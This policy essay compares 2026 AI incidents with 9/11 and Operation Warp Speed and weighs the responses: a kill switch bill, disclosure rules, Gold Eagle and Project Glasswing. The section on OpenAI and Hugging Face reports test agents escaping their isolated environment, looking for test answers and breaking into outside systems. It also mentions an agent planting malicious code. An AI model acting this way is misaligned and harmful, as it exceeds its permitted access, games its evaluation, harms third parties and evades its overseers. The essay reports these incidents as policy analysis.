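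Shlegeris says he is no expert on the war, and one commenter objected that he had left out oil. Another applied his argument to DeepSeek's R1, which had arguably strengthened the case for export controls on chips. The commenter thought it had nonetheless helped opponents of the controls by making Biden's policies look feckless. That fits Shlegeris's claim that a shock helps the people whose general outlook it seems to confirm, even when careful reasoning supports a different conclusion. His account adds to the idea of a policy window, because in 2001 the people with a plan already held high office. It gives no reason to expect acceleration in particular, since the result would depend on who was in power and what they already wanted.

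In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compares recent AI incidents to the warning signs in the months before the attacks. She recalls that an FBI memo had flagged suspicious students at Arizona flight schools and that intelligence officers knew two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody put the evidence together in a way that would have prompted action, which the 9/11 Commission called a failure of imagination. Easterly sees similar signals in two incidents of summer 2026, in which an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

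Easterly wants a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials to meet weekly. They would ask what is the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents, and report to one White House official with authority to order more testing or an emergency response. She thinks this needs no new agency or law.

Warnings are much easier to recognize after a disaster. Easterly's other examples, which include the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, are all disasters that somebody had predicted, and she acknowledges that not every warning deserves drastic action. The invasion of Iraq is a difficult case for her proposal because officials did build a frightening picture from incomplete evidence, and it was wrong. Her council would record the evidence for and against each scenario, which should help, but its assessments would be classified.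 Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to correct the errors about both Iraq and the missile gap.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out, looked for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in.

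Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its role on July 21. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that one of its teams had seen early signs in late May. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt.

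Easterly likens the incident only to the warnings before September 11, and it hardly resembles the attacks themselves. The anthrax letters are a closer parallel in one respect, because OpenAI ran the test partly to decide what safeguards its models needed, and the test itself caused the harm. But whoever mailed the anthrax did so deliberately, while no person told OpenAI's agents to attack anyone.

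### What followed, up to December 2026

The responses fall into three categories: restraint, acceleration and oversight. Oversight here means measures that let outsiders inspect or question AI companies without necessarily slowing them down.

| Response | Type | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some training | Restraint | Largest planned run still on hold in late August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Restraint, with some oversight | In a House committee in late November |
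| Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced AI | Restraint | Plans announced in September |
| Congressional inquiries | Oversight | Letters to OpenAI and a Senate hearing |
| Proposals for audits and disclosure | Oversight | No federal law by late November |
| Access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face's defenders | Acceleration | Granted in July |
| OpenAI's extra work on alignment and monitoring | Acceleration | Under way by August |

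The kill switch bill attracted the most attention. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, but a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything. Like the education bill of 1958, it was drafted before the events that caused alarm. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, DHS could order a shutdown and fine companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

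The bill might not have covered the incident that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold. That exclusion might not apply, though, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the session ended.

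Congress mostly asked questions. On July 31 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on September 30. Liu reports that at the hearing the Republican Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

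Calls for disclosure had a strong basis because no existing policy on frontier models had required either company to tell anyone about the hack, as Toner (2026) noted in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted regular tests of the best models inside companies, since current rules focus on public releases. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, wanted reporting rules too, but combined with acceleration. They proposed managed access for federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face had complained that safeguards on leading commercial models got in the way of its defense.

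In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that Washington was addressing the wrong problem. She said OpenAI had presented its own carelessness as proof of its models' power, so its apology also served as an advertisement. A kill switch is suited to an unstoppable machine but does little about a company that switches off safeguards and contains its tests badly. To address that problem, she recommended independent audits, liability and mandatory reporting. She added that the government already had something close to a kill switch, having used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Her warning that a bad rule would be hard to replace extends the ratchet argument to restraints on AI.

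OpenAI's August account supports much of this. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to the test, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But Klonick's claim that somebody "left the door open" goes too far, because the agents also exploited flaws nobody had known about. Better containment and the means to stop a model both seem worth having.

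No federal crash program followed in these months. Gold Eagle, which the next section covers, doesn't count as a response because it was announced before OpenAI disclosed its own role. The restraint that took effect was voluntary and partly temporary, and in November OpenAI introduced a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is poor evidence that warning shots produce restraint. The delay may also have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace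 the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

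## Operation Warp Speed, 2020, and the call for an AI version

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccinations began on December 14, 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genes, and no earlier vaccine had reached the public nearly as fast.

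Operation Warp Speed is the precedent that best fits the prediction of a defensive speedup, because the government accelerated vaccine development while it tried to suppress the spread of the virus.

### How the program saved time

A company normally tests a vaccine on animals, then on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and finally thousands. Each stage costs more than the last, so the company waits for results before paying for the next, and it leaves most of the manufacturing until the end.

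*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the program saved time. Every company that had begun its large final trial by January 2021 had done so before finishing its first small trial. One company spent three weeks reviewing its data before the final trial, a step that might usually take it six months. At least half the companies started testing on people before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, and the government carried much of the financial risk that a vaccine would fail and leave its doses worthless.

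The program took fewer risks with safety than its name suggests. Companies still collected safety data from a small group before enrolling thousands. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective in trials, and regulators authorized them for emergency use after the companies had followed participants for a median of two months. A full license usually requires at least six months of follow-up.

By December 2020, officials had also placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which required suppliers to fill those orders first. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

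The government paid vaccine companies on very different terms, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Pfizer took no federal money for development. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, but would pay only after regulators had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Moderna got $430 million in April for trials and other development work, then a $1.2 billion order in August for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. The government paid Moderna as it reached milestones, whether or not regulators had authorized the vaccine, and offered another $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January. Pfizer's doses cost more, but the government would have paid nothing for them if the vaccine had failed.

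The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. They met the deadline for the first doses, but bulk production took longer. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, about a fifth of the goal, and 226 million by March 29. By March 27 the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, but health workers had reported giving 147.8 million. State officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when.

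### Why back six vaccines?

The program supported six vaccines based on three technologies, or platforms. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless protein from the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a modified cold virus, and Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself.

Backing several vaccines raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30% chance of working and that the chances are independent. With six vaccines, the chance that all fail is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one works is about 88%. With only two, it is 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. Each additional vaccine adds less than the one before, with the second adding 21 percentage points and the sixth about five. But in a pandemic that kills thousands of people a day, five points may be worth a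 few billion dollars.

Real vaccines do not fail independently. All six trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the spike was the wrong target, in which case every vaccine would fail. For each vaccine to keep its overall 30% chance of working, it would need a 37.5% chance if the spike was the right target. The chance that at least one of the six works then falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^6), or about 75%, and adding more vaccines aimed at the spike could not raise it above 80%.

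The companies also shared factories. Emergent BioSolutions made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca, and in early 2021 it ruined about 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine by contaminating them with material from AstraZeneca's. An AI program could have the same weakness if it funded six tools for repairing software that all relied on one company's model.

### Old research and fading urgency

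Warp Speed finished work that scientists had begun long before. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. As with the satellites of 1958, the crisis sped up a technology that was nearly ready, and the same money might have bought much less in 2000.

The urgency didn't last. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. President Trump's second administration made cuts, although his first had created Warp Speed. In May 2025 HHS cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for work on vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza, and that August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

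The cuts reflect more than fading interest. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, and many of his supporters distrusted the vaccines. Congress's refusal to fund preparedness is better evidence that urgency fades. The ratchet effect that preserved the TSA did little for pandemic vaccines, perhaps because no permanent agency with tens of thousands of employees depended on the program.

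### Two proposals with the same name

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed a program to speed up AI in general. Its goal would be an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. The government would set benchmarks, coordinate computing power, fund some ambitious projects and protect companies from foreign spies. Laye preferred this to a new Manhattan Project because most of the leading researchers work for private companies. He was certain that the right effort would succeed within a year.

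Laye's program has no equivalent of the vaccine, since it would speed up frontier AI itself. It also addresses a funding shortage that AI companies don't have. Warp Speed paid for factories that vaccine companies would not otherwise have risked building so early, whereas investors were already investing heavily in AI.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, want a Warp Speed for cyber defense. They compare limiting access to a powerful model with a quarantine, which buys time but cures nobody. China kept COVID-19 out for two years, then suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened, because its vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them. To avoid a similar outcome in software, they propose work in three areas:

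- Triage: deciding whom to help first. One approach is to start with companies that protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers. Another is to start where a failure would hurt most, as in water, energy and transport.
- Translation: turning a model into a tool that a water utility can use. National laboratories could supply digital copies of control systems, so that engineers could test tools without risking the real ones. The government could also promise to buy tools that met a set standard, much as it did with Pfizer's vaccine.
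- Distribution: getting the tools into use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest placing engineers inside hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service program.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) had already proposed a similar effort in *Operation Patchlight* (2025), at $2.4 billion over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would pay for finding and repairing flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The other $1 billion would fund AI tools for people who defend critical infrastructure. Under the plan, AI companies would also give these defenders early access to new models and at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted use.

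Both plans are mainly about defensive AI, and neither depends on the government building a stronger model. But they need appropriations, cooperation among agencies and years of attention to unglamorous institutions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that these demands lead governments to neglect resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Restricting an AI company takes one order from the executive branch, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the company that created the risk. Strengthening thousands of hospitals and utilities requires ordinary government to work well, and in the United States it often doesn't.

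Kapoor and Narayanan think governments must either invest in resilience or eventually resort to harsher and less effective controls on AI. Warp Speed is partial evidence against their pessimism, since the US government coordinated agencies and companies when the pressure was great enough. But Warp Speed had only six main suppliers and one product. A cyber defense program would have to change practices in thousands of organizations, and no simple measure like the number of doses would show whether it was succeeding.

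### When the countermeasure is also the hazard

A more serious weakness of the vaccine comparison is that AI models are themselves dual use, whereas a vaccine does not make the virus more dangerous. The three vaccine platforms did not require researchers to grow the coronavirus. Some biodefense work is riskier, as the aftermath of the anthrax letters showed, but the problem is much more general with AI.

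The usual reply is that managed access gives defenders time to make repairs before attackers have a comparable model. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security depends on the gap between what defenders and attackers can do, so a powerful model could improve security even though it is dual use. They acknowledge that managed access delays useful products, makes companies' claims harder to check and divides organizations into those with access and those without.

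Kapoor and Narayanan offer some historical support for this optimism. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have outperformed people at finding certain kinds of flaws. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders know their own systems and have deeper access to them.

But a flaw remains a risk until organizations install the update that fixes it. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about eight months. IFP reports that hospitals take 491 days on average, or about 16 months, to apply critical security updates to their equipment. At that pace, attackers would get the capability long before the typical hospital had installed the update. Publishing an update can also make things worse for slow organizations, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

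Engineers cannot yet rely on AI to write the repairs by itself, either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. The three work for the security company 1Password and deliberately chose complex flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but the results are still a reason to keep skilled engineers involved.

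Coordination can work, though. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described a two-month effort to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security team had used an OpenAI model to find one of the flaws. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while companies including Cloudflare helped prepare protections before anyone announced the flaws. The security company Wiz had found the same flaws independently, which suggests that defenders can't count on a long head start.

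Paying engineers to install updates or replace old equipment avoids most of the dual-use problem and addresses the slowest part of the process.

### From Mythos to Gold Eagle

The closest real test came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed a similar coalition in May 2025, so here too a plan existed before people became alarmed.

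By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos but addresses the same problem. It gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed them to design a voluntary system in which AI companies could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order specifies that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

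Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained an export license. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

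Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce had authorized release to specific trusted partners by the end of June. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and access returned the next day. The episode fits Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention quite well, because the government acted before anyone had shown serious harm, restricted a company and its customers instead of an attacker, and bypassed normal rulemaking. The controls were also a real restraint, though they lasted less than three weeks.

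In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth said it brought "a wartime footing to the cyber domain", but it looks modest compared with Warp Speed.

| Mark of a crash program | Operation Warp Speed | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| New money | At least $20 billion by March 2021 | None announced |
| New or newly empowered organization | Partnership that could give its suppliers' orders priority | Clearinghouse that companies join voluntarily |
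| Shortened procedures | Overlapping trials and emergency authorization | Less duplicate scanning and shared priorities for repairs |
| Deadline | First doses by January 2021 | 30 days to form it, but no date for fixing flaws |

Gold Eagle is new, but it doesn't meet the definition of a crash program. The White House said it uses the government's existing authorities and resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The executive order shares several ideas with Operation Patchlight, including early access for defenders, but lacks the $2.4 billion. Private contributions like Anthropic's fill part of that gap, but free use of a model doesn't cover the salaries of a hospital's engineers.

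In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. The White House had said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws, but gave no numbers. No public count of repairs made through it seems to have appeared by early December.

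Glasswing's results are easier to check, and much work remains. By November 2, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not real vulnerabilities.

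The ledger may undercount the repairs. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities that Anthropic had helped find, and partners may have fixed others in their private code without announcing it. Even so, the gap is far wider than any in the vaccine program, where health workers had given about two thirds of the released doses by the end of March 2021.
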